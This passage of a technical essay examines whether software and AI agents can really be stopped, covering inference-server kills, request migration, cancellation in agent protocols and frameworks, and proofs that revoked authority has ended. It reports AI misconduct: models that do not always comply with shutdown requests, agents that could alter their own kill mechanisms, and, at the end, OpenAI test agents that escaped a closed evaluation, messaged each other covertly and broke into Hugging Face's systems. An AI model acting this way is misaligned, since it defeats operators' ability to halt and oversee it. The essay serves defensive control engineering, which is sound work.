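An orderly shutdown can even take longer. In what Candea and Fox call a casual comparison, they measured how long three systems took to restart after an orderly shutdown and after a crash:

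| System | Orderly restart | Restart after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat 8 (Linux) | 104 seconds | 75 seconds |
| JBoss 3.0 (application server) | 47 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Windows XP | 61 seconds | 48 seconds |

The systems lost no important data in these trials. When testers deliberately caused faults, a prototype that restarted small components individually also completed 78 percent more requests than a version without such restarts. These were small tests on software from 2003, and the reasoning behind the design supports it more than these results do.

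The design is demanding to implement. Components have to keep all important data in separate storage that can itself survive a crash, set a time limit on every call to another component, and hold resources under leases. Each request must carry enough information for a new copy of a component to continue it, including how long the request remains valid and whether it is idempotent. Candea and Fox expected such systems to be slower in normal operation, and knew of no existing system that met all these conditions.

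"Crash-Only Software" limits its proposal to systems that handle many short tasks inside one data centre, under one administration. Most requests have to be idempotent. For those that aren't, the paper lists three options: roll the action back, compensate for it, or tolerate the inconsistency that a retry causes.

The shop's payment falls outside these limits because it changes another company's records. If the payment company accepts idempotency keys, the shop's program can still be crash-only in practice, at least until the keys expire. If the program sends e-mails, the developers have to choose whether to risk sending duplicates or losing messages.

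An orderly shutdown leaves fewer payments in doubt, because the program can stop sending new requests, wait a few seconds for the outstanding answers, and record them before it exits. But the program may crash before it can do this, so developers have to write the recovery code anyway. Candea and Fox are therefore right that a program should never depend on an orderly shutdown, but an orderly shutdown is still worth having for a program that changes things outside its own storage.

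Crash-only design is also meant to bring a service back quickly. After a crash, other components may resend their unanswered requests, and the restarted component continues with them. If the operator stopped the program because the work was wrong, recovery would resume that work. Candea and Fox say their proposal does not by itself handle incorrect data or components that give wrong results.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

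Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than 460 million dollars because its software sent unwanted orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

The software, called SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and divided them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. Its servers still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to a different place in the program and did not retest Power Peg.

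In July 2012, Knight installed new code that was supposed to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had previously activated the old function. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, the failure developed as follows:

1. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
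2. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it no longer counted the shares already traded.
3. Senior staff saw large positions building up, but could not quickly tell where they came from. The technology team searched for the fault while the system went on trading.
4. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven correct servers. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the problem got worse.

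Reverting to an earlier version is a common response to a failed update, but here the earlier version contained the fault. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedures for staff to follow in such an incident, and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Knight also lacked an automatic stop. The account in which the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block any orders. The monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise an alarm, so it relied on people noticing. One trading group elsewhere in the company had some strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

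SMARS turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. When the orders stopped, Knight held about 3.5 billion dollars' worth of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold about 3.15 billion dollars' worth of shares in the other 74 stocks that it did not own and would have to buy back. Knight lost about 7 percent of the combined value of these positions. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay another 12 million dollars to settle the charges.

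The recovery methods described above would not have prevented this. The exchanges had completed each trade correctly, so there were no unfinished transactions to roll back. Each child order was a new order, not a retry, so it would have had its own idempotency key. Knight could only compensate by selling the shares it held and buying back those it had sold, at whatever prices the market offered. If the trades had come at an even rate and Knight had disconnected SMARS after five minutes, it would still have had about 440,000 trades to deal with.

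## Can a language model be stopped whatever it is computing?

Knight's engineers could have stopped the orders by disconnecting the servers, without first finding the fault in Power Peg. An operator can likewise stop a language model without understanding what it computes, because of how an inference server works.

### One round at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. They are unrelated to fencing tokens and credential tokens. The inference server converts a request's text into a list of tokens, then uses the model's weights to score how likely each token in the model's vocabulary is to come next. The server picks one token, adds it to the list, and starts again with the longer list.

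Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, describes this loop using vLLM's code from August 2025. As long as the server has requests to process, it repeats three stages:

1. It chooses the requests for this round and reserves memory for them.
2. The GPUs compute the scores, and the server selects the next token for each request. The request's settings determine how much chance plays a part in the selection.
3. The server appends each new token to its request and checks whether the request is finished.

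Ordinary server code ends a request when it reaches a length limit, when the output contains stop text that the user specified, or when the selected token is a special one that marks the end. Developers can set vLLM to ignore the end marker, which is useful for speed tests. The server can also prevent the model from producing certain tokens. For example, if a developer requires a fixed output format, the server sets the score of every token that would break the format to minus infinity.

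The model has no process of its own that could start the next round of computation, so if the server's loop stops, the weights are only data in memory.

A GPU must read all the weights from its memory in every round, even to compute one token for one user. To use the hardware better, the server processes many requests in the same round. It joins their tokens into one long sequence, in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens of its own request. After every round, the server removes finished requests and adds waiting ones, which engineers call continuous batching. In one round, the same processes on the same GPUs might compute the next word of a poem for one user and part of a tool call for another user's agent.

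### The key-value cache

The server keeps intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. For each token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. The server stores these lists in GPU memory, in what is called the key-value cache. *FailSafe* (2025) explains that the server first fills this cache during the prefill phase, which processes all the input tokens together. After that, the GPUs process only the newest token in each round.

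The cache is large. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. Each layer has 8 key-value heads, which are units that each store a key and a value of 128 numbers for every token. At 2 bytes per number, *KV-LTM* (2026) calculates the size per token as

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

where the 2 at the start stands for the key and the value. This is about 0.33 MB for one token. In English, the text of a token takes up about four bytes, so the cache is roughly 80,000 times as large as the text:

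| Length of the conversation | Text | Key-value cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | About 4 KB | 328 MB |
| 20,000 tokens | About 80 KB | 6.6 GB |
| 128,000 tokens | About 0.5 MB | 41.9 GB |

Some models need a smaller cache. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its keys and values and needs 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for the largest Llama-3.1 model (*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025). Qwen3.6-27B needs 65,536 bytes per token because only 16 of its 64 layers store keys and values for every token (*Minima-KV*, 2026). The other layers keep a state that does not grow with the text. Even in these models, the cache is more than 10,000 times as large as the text.

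Despite the cache's size, a server can recompute all of it from the text and the weights, apart from small rounding differences. When vLLM runs out of space in normal operation, it can discard the cache of a low-priority request and recompute it later.

### Why a forced kill does not depend on the computation

The argument that an operator can stop a model whatever it is computing has three premises and a conclusion:

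1. A model can affect the world only through code that the inference server executes, or that another program executes after receiving the server's output.
2. The server's processes run only while the kernel gives them processor time.
3. A forced kill executes none of the server's code.
4. Therefore, nothing in the model's current computation can delay or prevent a forced kill.

Suppose one server is computing a cake recipe and another is computing a plan for avoiding shutdown. Both servers hold their results so far as numbers in memory. After a SIGKILL, the kernel reclaims this memory without interpreting the numbers. The amount of memory is also about the same, because vLLM reserves its cache space at startup. A more capable model might produce a better plan, but the plan could affect the kill only if some program had acted on it beforehand.

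The GPUs run alongside the main processor. The server gives them work in batches, so they may finish an operation after the server has died. But the result is left in GPU memory, and without the server, no code selects a token from it or sends anything to a user.

### SIGTERM depends on the server

The argument does not cover stop requests. A server can have a handler for SIGTERM, but the handler is part of the server, not the model. The kernel delivers the signal to a process, and nothing adds it to the model's input text.

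In vLLM, the engine core, which schedules the work, has a handler that does little more than set a flag and wake the loop if it is idle. The loop checks the flag before each round. The next step depends on a time limit in the server's configuration. If the limit is zero, the server aborts all unfinished requests and notifies the clients. If it is longer, the server rejects new requests but continues with the existing ones. Engineers call this draining. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running inference servers on many machines, drains by default, according to the company's *Graceful Shutdown*.

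While a server is draining, the length of the model's output affects how long the shutdown takes. At 50 tokens a second, a 100-token answer takes two seconds and a 30,000-token answer takes ten minutes. The server's time limit and the grace period of a supervisor such as Kubernetes therefore matter.

Ordinary programming errors can also prevent SIGTERM from working. vLLM has a separate flag for a SIGTERM that arrives while the engine is still starting, because the handler has no engine to stop yet. PyTorch, a library for running and training models, has included a SIGTERM handler that raises an exception, an error the surrounding program is supposed to deal with. Its developers warn that if the program silently ignores the exception, the process will never end. To cover such failures, the part of vLLM that manages the engine processes can force-kill them and their workers.

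An operator can also add a message to the transcript that asks the model to stop. This is a stop request, not a forced kill, and Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that some models do not always comply.

### When the GPU or its driver hangs

The kernel controls a GPU through a driver, which is also kernel code. When a server process exits, the driver has to stop the process's remaining GPU work and release its GPU memory. If the GPU no longer responds, the driver may wait indefinitely, and the process stays in uninterruptible sleep despite the SIGKILL.

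No further tokens reach anyone, but the GPU memory may remain occupied until an administrator resets the GPU or restarts the machine.

The subject of the text a language model is processing is unlikely to prevent it from being stopped. vLLM normally records the sequence of GPU operations at startup and replays it as the model generates text, so writing a recipe and writing a plan to avoid shutdown involve much the same operations with different numbers. However, a request of unusual length or format could trigger a bug in the server or the driver. If the bug is in the server, a forced kill still works, even if an attacker is running their own code inside the server process. A bug that gave an attacker control of the operating system's kernel would be more serious, because the kernel carries out the forced kill.

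### When the model runs on several machines

A kernel can kill only the processes on its own machine. The 405-billion-weight model described earlier needs 16 GPUs, usually in two machines with eight each, so an administrator has to kill the model server's processes on both machines to stop all of them.

When one copy of a model is split across several GPUs, killing the processes on one of them is normally enough to stop that copy's output. *LUMEN* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures in inference services, notes that these GPUs depend on each other so closely that the failure of any one disables the whole copy. The others cannot complete a round of computation without the failed GPU's share of the weights.

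The remaining processes may still stay in memory for a while. One version of vLLM's *multiproc executor*, which manages the GPU workers, shuts down the whole group if any worker dies unexpectedly. It can also signal workers to exit by closing a pipe, a connection between two processes. A worker has to run its own code to respond, so one that is stuck waiting for a missing GPU may not exit. An administrator should therefore check every machine and force-kill any processes that are left, for instance through the cgroup on each machine.

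### When another server takes over

Operators of large services expect servers to fail. *GhostServe* (2026) cites a Microsoft study of 156 serious production incidents, in which about 60 percent of the failures occurred in the inference engine. To spare users from such failures, a service may automatically continue a request on another server that runs the same model.

NVIDIA's *Request Migration Architecture* describes how Dynamo does this:

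1. A program in front of the servers, the frontend, sends a request to one of them. It records the tokens of the prompt and adds every token that the server returns.
2. The server dies in the middle of the answer, and the frontend detects that the connection has broken.
3. The frontend sends the prompt and all the tokens so far to a second server.
4. The second server processes this text and continues the answer from the next token.

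The user sees one continuous answer. If an administrator kills the first server to stop this request, the server stops, but the request is running again a moment later because the frontend detects only a broken connection and cannot distinguish a deliberate kill from a power failure.

Migration is off by default in Dynamo, according to NVIDIA's *Request Migration*. NVIDIA suggests a starting limit of three migrations per request, so the same request could run on up to four servers. Dynamo does not migrate requests that ask for several alternative answers or for output in a fixed format. If it migrated a fixed-format request, the new server would begin checking the format from the start even though part of the answer already exists, which could garble the output.

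Even without migration, the harness may automatically resend a failed request. To stop a particular request permanently, the operator has to cancel it in the program that would resend it, or stop that program first.

### When an agent can change what should stop it

An agent can use its tools to change files and settings, and these changes remain when someone later attempts a kill. If the harness runs commands with administrator rights on the machine that hosts the inference server, a command could change the supervisor's configuration or the script that an operator uses in an emergency. With enough rights, a command could even alter the kernel, which controls the server's processes. The operator could then no longer be sure of controlling the kernel.

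This could happen by accident. An agent asked to make a service more reliable might set the supervisor to restart every process that dies, including the one that runs the agent.

Operators can prevent this by keeping the stopping mechanism out of the agent's reach. In the Codex example, the commands run on the user's computer and the inference server belongs to a provider, so the commands have no special access to the server's kernel. If the tools and the inference servers run in the same data centre, the operator can put the tools on separate machines and give them credentials that do not work for the supervisor, the inference servers or the remote power switches. A power switch that the agent cannot reach still works even if the agent has changed the kernel.

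### What a kill destroys, and how a session resumes

After a forced kill of an inference server, most of what a session needs still exists elsewhere:

| Item | After the kill |
|---|---|
| Key-value cache | Lost, unless the service keeps a copy elsewhere |
| Tokens that the server has computed but not yet sent | Lost |
| Tokens that the harness has already received | The harness still has them |
| Requests waiting for their turn | Lost on this server, but clients can send them again |
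| Weights | The copy in GPU memory is gone, but the file stays on the disk |
| Transcript | The harness or the session log still has it |

Suppose a coding agent using Llama-3.3-70B has worked through 20,000 tokens when its server is killed, destroying about 6.6 GB of cache. The harness still has the transcript, about 80 KB of text, and sends it to another server with the same weights. If that server splits long prompts into pieces of 1,024 tokens, as in LUMEN's example, it needs 20 rounds to rebuild the cache. It then continues from where the first server stopped. The rest of the answer may differ from what the first server would have produced, because choosing tokens normally involves chance.

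A different model can also take over, although it has to compute its own cache. Biyani and colleagues cut recorded sessions at various points and gave the first part of each to seven models. The models could respond from that point even when another model had produced the recording.

Rebuilding the cache takes longer for longer texts, and GhostServe describes it as demanding for requests with millions of tokens, so researchers have designed systems that save the cache as well. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) describes a separate store that keeps copies of the cache. When a server fails, the store writes the copy directly into the GPU memory of another server, which continues from the last saved token. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) copies caches to other machines in the background during normal operation. KV-LTM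 proposes keeping the caches of personal assistants permanently, as a form of long-term memory. In such systems, an operator cannot assume that killing the server has removed the cache.

The transcript matters more than the saved cache for stopping a session permanently. If the cache is deleted, anyone with the transcript and access to a suitable model can still continue the session, though restarting it takes longer.

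### Stopping one request, one server or a whole model

The kernel cannot force-kill a single request on a server shared by many users, because all the requests in a round run in the same processes. To end one request and leave the others running, an operator has to rely on the server's own code.

| Action | What carries it out | What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aborting one request | The server's own code | That request | Other requests, and the harness that sent it |
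| Force-killing one server | The kernel on each machine involved | All requests on that server | The same model on other servers |
| Withdrawing a model from service | The provider, across all its servers | All use of the model through that provider | Copies of the weights that others hold |

A client program aborts a request in vLLM by sending the engine a message with the request's number. The engine checks for such messages between rounds and briefly while it waits for the GPUs. If a round takes unusually long, the engine stops checking and handles the message when the round ends. The server then removes the request from its lists and frees the request's part of the cache. Software often sends the message automatically. NVIDIA's *Request Cancellation Architecture* describes how the frontend in Dynamo watches each client's connection and can cancel a request when the client disconnects.

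After aborting a request, vLLM by default marks the request's cache space as free but leaves the contents there until it overwrites them. If the harness sends the same transcript again before then, the server can reuse the old cache and resume more quickly.

An abort is a request that the server's loop must process, so it fails if the loop hangs. The operator then has to force-kill the server, which also interrupts everyone else's requests. An operator who expects to need a forced kill for a particular agent can run it on its own inference server. This costs more because the GPUs can't also serve other users, but the operator can then kill the server without affecting anyone else.

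vLLM can also pause. It can be set to reject new requests while paused, with an error that invites the client to try again once generation resumes. A harness that follows this advice will continue its task later, so a pause only postpones the work.

To withdraw a model from service, the provider has to make its frontends refuse requests for that model, set the desired number of servers to zero, and wait until the processes have ended on every machine. Any other company that hosts the model has to do the same. Stopping the model does not technically require deleting the weights, though the law may, and the provider can bring the model back by reloading them unless it deletes every copy. Even then, anyone who has downloaded the weights of an open model such as Llama-3.3-70B can still run it on their own machines.

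## Does cancelling an AI agent stop what it has set in motion?

When a provider withdraws a model from service, the model can no longer request actions through that provider. Actions the agent has already requested may still be under way elsewhere, often in programs that neither the provider nor the agent's operator controls. Many agent products have a cancel button that sends a stop request to the harness, but how much this stops depends on where the harness has sent the work.

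### Where an agent's work goes

Suppose a company uses an agent to organise a conference. Within an hour, the agent's tool calls might have started work in seven different places:

| Where the work is | Example | What happens if an operator force-kills the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Another thread of the harness | A tool uploads the programme to a website | The thread ends too, but the website keeps what it has received |
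| A child program | A script resizes 3,000 photographs | The script continues, unless the operator kills the whole cgroup |
| A sub-agent, meaning another agent that takes over part of the task | A travel company's agent books flights for the speakers | The sub-agent continues under its own harness |
| A queue, which holds requests until a program is free to carry them out | 500 invitations wait for the mailing program | The mailing program sends them when their turn comes |
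| A scheduled job | A reminder goes out every Monday | The scheduler starts the job again each Monday |
| A webhook, which makes a service contact a given web address whenever something happens | Each new registration triggers an order for a meal | The orders continue |
| A derived credential, which a program obtains by using another credential | The sub-agent has its own token for the company's calendar | The token works until it expires or somebody revokes it |

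*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses "carrier" to mean anything that can preserve, pass on or use an agent's authority. Its list of carriers includes reservations, timers and records of requests that a program will retry.

Cancelling an AI agent can stop even less than a forced kill, because a cancelled harness keeps running and a tool on one of its threads may still finish.

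### What a cancel call promises

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting harnesses to tools. The harness acts as the client, and a program called an MCP server offers the tools. *Cancellation* (2026), part of the protocol's 28 July 2026 revision, lets a client cancel a request that is still in progress. The server should then stop working on it, free the resources and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it, or cannot cancel it.

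The cancellation can also arrive too late because of network delay. By then the server may have finished the work and even sent its response, which the client should ignore. Ignoring it keeps the protocol simple, but the client then discards the message that would have shown that the action took place. For example, if a user cancels a hotel booking just after the hotel has accepted it, the harness may display "cancelled" even though the booking exists.

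The protocol has two ways of signalling a cancellation, and only one still works when somebody kills the harness. Over HTTP, the client cancels by closing the connection, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. The kernel closes a killed harness's connections, so a forced kill also cancels the requests in progress. If the server is a local program that exchanges text directly with the harness, the client has to send a cancellation message, which a killed harness cannot do.

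When a server receives a long task, it can return a task number immediately and continue the work in the background. Closing the connection does not cancel the task. The client has to send a separate cancel call with the task's number, and the server must acknowledge it. But according to the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, "A server is not obligated to actually stop the work". After the acknowledgement, the task may still have the status "working", and it may end as "completed" instead of "cancelled". The client may delete its records of the task as soon as it has sent the call, in which case it has no record of how the task ended.

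Losing a task number makes a background task harder to stop. The protocol recommends that clients save task numbers to disk so that the clients can continue after a crash. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the July 2026 revision removed the call that listed tasks. If an operator kills a harness that kept its task numbers only in memory, a new harness has no standard call to find those tasks, and the operator would have to look for them through the service.

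Software libraries for the Model Context Protocol rely on the tool to stop itself. In the library for the Ruby programming language, a cancellation sets a marker that a long-running tool is supposed to check from time to time. The library does not force the tool to stop, so a tool that never checks the marker finishes its work, and the server does not send the response.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent give tasks to another, has a similar cancel call. According to pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, which documents an A2A client library, the server will try to cancel the task, but the task may have already finished or cancellation may not be supported. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the same call in one of Google's products, says developers should expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation. However, a flight-booking agent could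 stop sending updates and still complete a purchase, so the end of updates does not show that the work has stopped.

Neither protocol could guarantee much more, because many tools cannot cancel an action after its commit point, and a standard that required every tool to stop immediately would exclude them. The acknowledgement is therefore evidence that the stop request arrived, but the operator has to check the outcome with the service that carries out the action.

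### Testing what happens after a cancellation

Most developers build harnesses with an agent framework, a library that calls the model, runs the tools and provides functions for cancelling a run or setting a deadline. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks: five Python libraries (LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI) and LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph.

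The tests, which Khan calls probes, do not use a language model, because what happens after a cancellation depends on the framework's code. Each one works roughly like this:

1. A small program starts a run in the framework. The run contains a tool, which is an ordinary function.
2. The tool takes some time and then adds an entry to a log. The entry stands for the effect, such as a payment, and marks its commit point.
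3. While the tool is running, the program cancels the run or lets a deadline pass.
4. The program compares the time of the log entry with the time at which the framework reported the cancellation or timeout.

Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation. He calls an effect a cancellation orphan if it occurs after the caller has learned of the cancellation, and a timeout zombie if it occurs after the caller has learned of a timeout. Timeout zombies are unrelated to kernel zombie processes.

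The results depended on whether the tool was asynchronous or blocking. An asynchronous tool returns control to the framework's scheduler whenever it has to wait, such as for network data. A blocking tool keeps control while it waits, so frameworks usually run it on a worker thread to avoid holding up everything else.

| Framework | Cancelling a tool on a worker thread | Cancelling an asynchronous tool | Deadline passes |
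|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Effect still occurs | Tool stops | Effect occurs after the timeout |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Effect still occurs | No result | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Effect still occurs | Tool stops | Effect occurs after the timeout |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Effect still occurs | Tool stops | Asynchronous tools stop, and the framework refuses to set a timeout on other tools |
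| CrewAI | Effect still occurs | No result | The caller waits past the deadline, the effect occurs, and only then does the error appear |
| LangGraph.js | Does not apply | Effect still occurs | Effect occurs after the timeout |

In Python, the scheduler can deliver a cancellation to an asynchronous tool at a point where the tool waits. It cannot do this for a tool running in a worker thread, and Python offers no safe way to end a thread from outside. Khan explains that JavaScript's promises, the objects that represent unfinished asynchronous work, cannot be interrupted. LangGraph.js therefore acknowledged the cancellation while the tool kept running and produced its effect.

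Two tools with the same name and purpose can respond differently to cancellation because one developer wrote an asynchronous function and another used an older library that blocks. The person who presses the cancel button normally cannot see this difference.

Even the results marked "Tool stops" show only that a tool cancelled before its commit point did not go on to reach it. If a tool has already sent a payment request, cancelling it ends only its wait for the response.

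The timeout results are weaker evidence about LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework themselves, because the versions Khan tested had no built-in time limit for a run. He set the deadline in the surrounding Python program, as a developer would have to do. The OpenAI Agents SDK takes another approach and raises an error before the agent runs if a developer tries to put a time limit on a tool that cannot be stopped.

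### Approval pauses and resumed runs

Khan's main finding concerns a related kind of stop, in which a framework pauses a run until a person approves an action. If another action in the same step does not need approval, it goes ahead during the pause, so rejecting the plan afterwards does not prevent it. The second action went ahead in all five frameworks that ask for approval beforehand. The test did not apply to CrewAI, which asks for feedback only after the tool has run.

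Khan tested whether real models produce such steps by connecting four of them to LangGraph and giving each three tasks, 100 times per task. An action took effect during the pause in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. He chose these tasks because they tend to produce the problem. On ordinary customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, two models mostly performed one consequential action at a time, although GPT-4o requested two together in 9 of 52 cases. It is still unknown how often the problem occurs in daily use.

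Resuming a paused run can also repeat actions. Both versions of LangGraph restart a step from its beginning after a pause, so they repeated an action that the step had already completed. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK record finished work and did not repeat it. Repeating an idempotent action would be harmless.

### Does a more robust engine help?

Khan ran the same kinds of test on Temporal, an engine that records each finished step of a program so that another machine can continue after a crash. When Temporal resumed, it reused the recorded result of a finished action instead of repeating the action. But its cancellation also depends on the tool, because Temporal delivers cancellations only in its replies to heartbeats, regular signals that a tool can send. When Khan cancelled a tool that sent heartbeats, the tool stopped before producing its effect.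 The same tool without heartbeats completed its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. A tool that ran past its deadline also completed its effect after the timeout.

Temporal's documentation describes cancellation as cooperative, so Khan does not count these results as contradicting it. For the six frameworks, he argues that the documentation and names such as "cancel" and "timeout" lead operators to expect more than they get. He leaves open whether each gap is a bug or a deliberate choice.

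In *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint, the independent researcher Khan also proposes his own remedy, a program called SoundGate that every action must pass through before its commit point. Once an operator cancels a run, SoundGate refuses all further actions from it, which is fencing in the narrow sense described earlier. The evidence that SoundGate works comes from Khan's own tests, in which it blocked every type of violation he had measured. It can do so only if no tool can bypass it.

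The measurements come from a single author, but they are fairly convincing because they agree with the way Python threads and JavaScript promises work, and anyone can repeat them without paying for a model. Khan also searched the frameworks' public bug reports and found two separate complaints about cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph workflow did not stop when cancelled. In the other, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. These complaints show that users encounter the problem, but not how often. The tests cover only particular versions from 2026 and very small programs.

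### Three successful stops and a late effect

An operator who distrusts the cancel call can also revoke the agent's credential and check that its process has ended. Zhu and Wang show that an effect can occur even if all three steps succeed. Their counterexample involves a worker, a program on another server that carries out tasks for two separate clients. With a hotel booking as the task, it goes like this:

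1. Client A's agent makes a provisional reservation at a hotel and puts a message in a queue, asking the worker to confirm it.
2. Client A cancels the agent, and the agent's server replies that the cancellation succeeded.
3. Client A revokes the token that the agent used.
4. Client A checks that the agent's process has ended.
5. The worker takes the message from the queue and confirms the reservation.

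Nothing malfunctioned. The queue had accepted the message before the cancellation, and the worker did not need the agent's token to act on it. Client A could ask the worker's operator to shut the worker down, but this would also stop its work for client B, who has not cancelled anything.

What client A needs is quiescence, the state in which authority that has been withdrawn can no longer cause any new effect. Zhu and Wang compare it with what an operator can observe:

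| What the operator observes | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges the cancellation | The service accepted the request or tried to cancel | The work, its sub-tasks and messages already passed on may still cause effects |
| The process has ended | That one process is gone | Remote tasks, queues, triggers and other credentials may continue |
| The issuer has revoked a token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Derived credentials may still work, and services may finish work they have already accepted |
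| The issuer has withdrawn one delegated permission | Nobody can rely on that permission any more | Messages and tasks that it produced earlier may still cause effects |
| One service reports that no work is left | That service has nothing outstanding | A message may be on its way from another service |
| All processes are idle and no messages are in transit | The computation has finished | A stored credential, a scheduled job or a prepared payment may start something new |

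The fifth row can mislead an operator who checks each service in turn. Suppose service P reports that it has nothing to send, and then sends one last message. Service Q reports that it has received nothing, and then the message arrives. Both reports were correct at the time, but together they wrongly suggest that everything has finished.

### A protocol for proving quiescence

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that numbers each grant of authority, much as a lock service numbers its fencing tokens. When an operator withdraws the authority, a central record retires the current number so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Zhu and Wang call this the cut. Each service that can cause an effect then installs a fence that rejects requests relying on the old number. The services also report every message they passed to one another, and a program matches the messages each one sent against those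 the others received.

The result is one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" requires complete evidence from every service on the list. "Not quiescent" means that somebody has found a task, message or permission that can still cause an effect. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing, for instance because a service does not respond. Waiting longer never turns an indeterminate result into a success. If client B has independently authorised the same work, the worker can continue only after the record shows that the work now relies on B's authority alone.

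To test the protocol, Zhu and Wang wrote 17 cases and specified the correct outcome of each in advance. In the central comparison, a worker process had already scheduled an effect when the operator intervened:

| Intervention | Cases | What happened to the late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut and fence | 2 | Rejected in both |
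| Cut and fence, then a restart | 1 | Rejected |
| Cut and fence, with a second process that still had old data | 1 | Rejected |

The second row is the most informative. The central record had already retired the authority, so nobody could obtain new permissions, but the scheduled effect still happened because the service carrying it out did not check for the change. The other ten cases covered situations such as missing evidence, messages in transit and work with a second authorisation. All 17 cases had the specified outcome. A separately written checking program gave the same results and also rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide an error.

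These results show that the software follows its own rules in the cases its designers thought of. The tests ran locally and used no real mail server, bank or MCP server. The "services" were labels within the test, and the effects were entries in a record. Zhu and Wang also did not measure token revocation or process exit on real services, and they base their claims about both on reasoning.

A real deployment would be harder because the protocol needs every service to install a fence or supply equivalent evidence, and most services that agents use today do not offer this. If a service has no fence, expiry date, final receipt or way to query its state, the verdict can only be "indeterminate". Quiescence also does not undo completed actions. If the hotel confirmed the reservation before it installed its fence, the reservation stands, and the protocol only requires a record of it.

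### When a service reports too early that access has ended

A fence at a service works only if the service enforces it late enough in handling a request. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, found an example in Kafka, which stores streams of records on several servers called brokers. He paused a client's request to add a record just after a broker had checked the client's permission. He then deleted the permission and waited until every broker had applied the change. When the request resumed, the broker still added the record because it had already checked the permission.

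An operator would reasonably have believed that the client could no longer write anything. Santos-Grueiro calls the last point at which anyone can prevent an effect its "effect frontier". In Kafka, this is when the broker adds the record, which happens after the permission check. The system can truthfully report that the revocation is complete only after it has accounted for every request between those two points.

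Santos-Grueiro built a gate for Kafka that, after a revocation, blocks new requests that rely on the old permission and waits for earlier ones to finish before it reports success. A paused request may still add its record, but the operator gets the confirmation only afterwards, when no more records can follow under that permission. In a test installation, the gate worked without blocking unrelated requests, but he tested it with only one type of write and a fixed set of brokers.

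The messaging system NATS has a similar problem. It can report no stored or pending messages while a program is still processing a message it has already received. That program may then publish new messages. An operator who looks only at the empty queue would miss the unfinished work.

Not every remaining task is a reason for concern. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes three conditions:

- Future-use closure means that nobody can obtain a new authorisation under the withdrawn permission.
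- Effect closure means that no earlier authorisation can still lead to an effect that the application's rules forbid.
- Quiescence means that no earlier authorisation can lead to any further effect, whether or not the rules allow it.

The Kafka operator had future-use closure when the late record arrived. The difference between effect closure and quiescence matters when an operator wants to let approved work finish. Suppose an agent has approval to merge a particular version of some code on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. GitHub's own interface lets the agent specify the approved version and refuses the merge if someone has changed the code since. The merge can then safely continue after the operator has withdrawn the agent's access, so there is effect closure without quiescence. The GitHub tool for MCP that Santos-Grueiro tested had no way to specify the version, and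 in a controlled run it merged a version that nobody had reviewed.

Santos-Grueiro chose his examples, which also include Kubernetes, to cover different kinds of failure, not to estimate how common they are. His proofs hold only for the routes described in the model of a service. Zhu and Wang's protocol is similarly limited to the services on its list. An agent with an unrestricted command line can create a scheduled job or open an account that isn't on any list. To be able to prove that an agent's authority has ended, an operator therefore has to restrict in advance which services the agent can reach.

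### OpenAI and Hugging Face, June and July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. They had access to an internal service called Artifactory, which supplied software packages, and had begun using it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI's technical report on the incident contains a detailed timeline:

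| Date | Detection and response | What continued or returned |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run and the agents' messages. On-call staff advise that stopping the run is unnecessary | The run continues |
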